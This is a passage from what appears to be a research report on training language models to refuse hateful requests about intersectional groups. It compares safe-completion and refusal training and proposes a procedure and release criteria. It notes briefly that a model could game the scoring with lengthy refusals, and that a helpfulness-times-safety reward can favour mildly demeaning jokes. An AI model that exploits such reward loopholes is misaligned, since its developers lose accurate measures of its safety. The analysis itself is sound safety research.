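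On the matching harmless questions, two models scored at least as well as before training, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The scoring also favours refusals, because a refusal counts as a success on the dangerous questions, while only a one-sentence refusal counts as a failure on the harmless ones. A model that learned to refuse at length could therefore score well on both.

This method can spread good behaviour only if some prompt already produces it. If the model writes an insult about Mexican women even when asked directly, the teacher will give the insult a high probability. Prompting the teacher with a request about women wouldn't work well, because the teacher would give a low probability to any mention of Mexicans, even in a refusal. A system prompt with a rule about combined groups, as in the SAGE-Eval experiment, would be a better prompt for the teacher. This might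 work, since Anthropic's system prompt greatly reduced unsafe responses from Claude Fable 5.1, but it is untested for combined groups.

### Rewarding safe replies instead of refusals

The safe-completion training behind GPT-5 scores the reply rather than the user's apparent intent. A joke that demeans Mexican women should therefore get no reward, whether the user asked for it directly or as a line in a story. This makes the approach promising for requests framed in new ways.

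To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated the models' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests related to illegal behaviour. They judged 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They also found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, with 90% of its replies judged safe compared with 85%, but those models differ in many other ways.

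The reviewers did not rate replies about hate speech, but an automated comparison on about 9,000 requests included them. In that comparison, safe-completion training made replies to openly hateful requests safer, both in the controlled experiment and in GPT-5. Some of these requests may have involved groups or framings missing from training, but Yuan and colleagues did not report results for those requests separately, so the improvement is not evidence of transfer to new groups.

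Because the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, it could also encourage mild insults. Suppose a slightly demeaning joke scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, while a harmless alternative scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The joke gets a reward of 0.63 and the alternative gets 0.5. The alternative would get the higher reward only if the joke's safety score were below about 0.56.

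The scoring system also has to recognise hate against every group. If it misses a stereotype about Black women, as Shah and colleagues' classifier probably often did, training will reward the model for repeating it. Developers should test the scoring system on stereotypes about combined groups before using it for training.

### A procedure for combined groups

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure, but not the whole of it.

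1. **Start with weak single groups, then add weak combinations.** If the effects of groups on refusal add, better protection for disabled people should also help disabled women and disabled Muslims. Next come pairs that do worse than the additive prediction, and documented stereotypes about combined groups, which examples about single groups can't teach. This order is inferred from the kernel theory and the additive prediction.

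2. **Spread the new examples over many pairs.** Ten refusals for each of 20 pairs should transfer better than 200 refusals for one pair, because the model has less opportunity to memorise particular combinations. Theory and experiments with image models support this, but for refusals it is inferred.

3. **Add a harmless twin for each hostile request, and give reasons in the replies.** Earlier experiments showed that models trained without harmless examples soon refuse almost everything. Reasons helped in the tests of illegal requests and blackmail. Their benefit for hate against combined groups is inferred.

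4. **Train for consistency between direct and framed requests.** Han and colleagues tested this for role play with three fairly small models. Its use for hate speech and other framings is inferred, and developers should check for lost abilities afterwards.

5. **Hold out several kinds of cases.** These should include about a fifth of the pairs, one family of framings and some of the stereotypes, each with harmless twins. Brito and colleagues tested holding out a single group and a framing, but holding out pairs is an inference from tests such as SCAN. The hostile requests should come from a writer or model that supplied no training data, as half of them did in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

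A developer should also train an experimental copy without any examples about one whole attribute, such as disability. This would be a much harder test than leaving out only the examples about Native Americans. The developer should still train the released model on the disability examples, because otherwise the developer would knowingly leave disabled people with less protection.

Developers should leave some of the held-out cases unused until the final decision. If they compare 20 versions of a model on the same cases and choose the best, its score will be high partly by chance and will overstate how well it performs on new cases.

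The following rules for a release are judgements, not experimental findings:

| Result for the final model | Decision |
|---|---|
| It protects a combined group less than both comparison groups that share one of its attributes, and new templates confirm this | Stop |
| It refuses more harmless twins, with no improvement in d′ on held-out cases | Stop |
| It repeatedly presents a known stereotype about a combined group as true | Stop |
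| A held-out framing removes most of the protection that a group has against direct requests | Stop |
| Trained pairs improve but held-out pairs do not | Do not claim transfer; release only if the held-out rates are acceptable in themselves |

For example, suppose a developer tests 400 hostile requests about each group, and the model declines 96% of those about Mexican men, 95% about white women and 88% about Mexican women. The seven-point gap between white women and Mexican women is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the developer chose this comparison in advance. If new templates give a similar result, the developer should not release the model, even though its average refusal rate is 93%.
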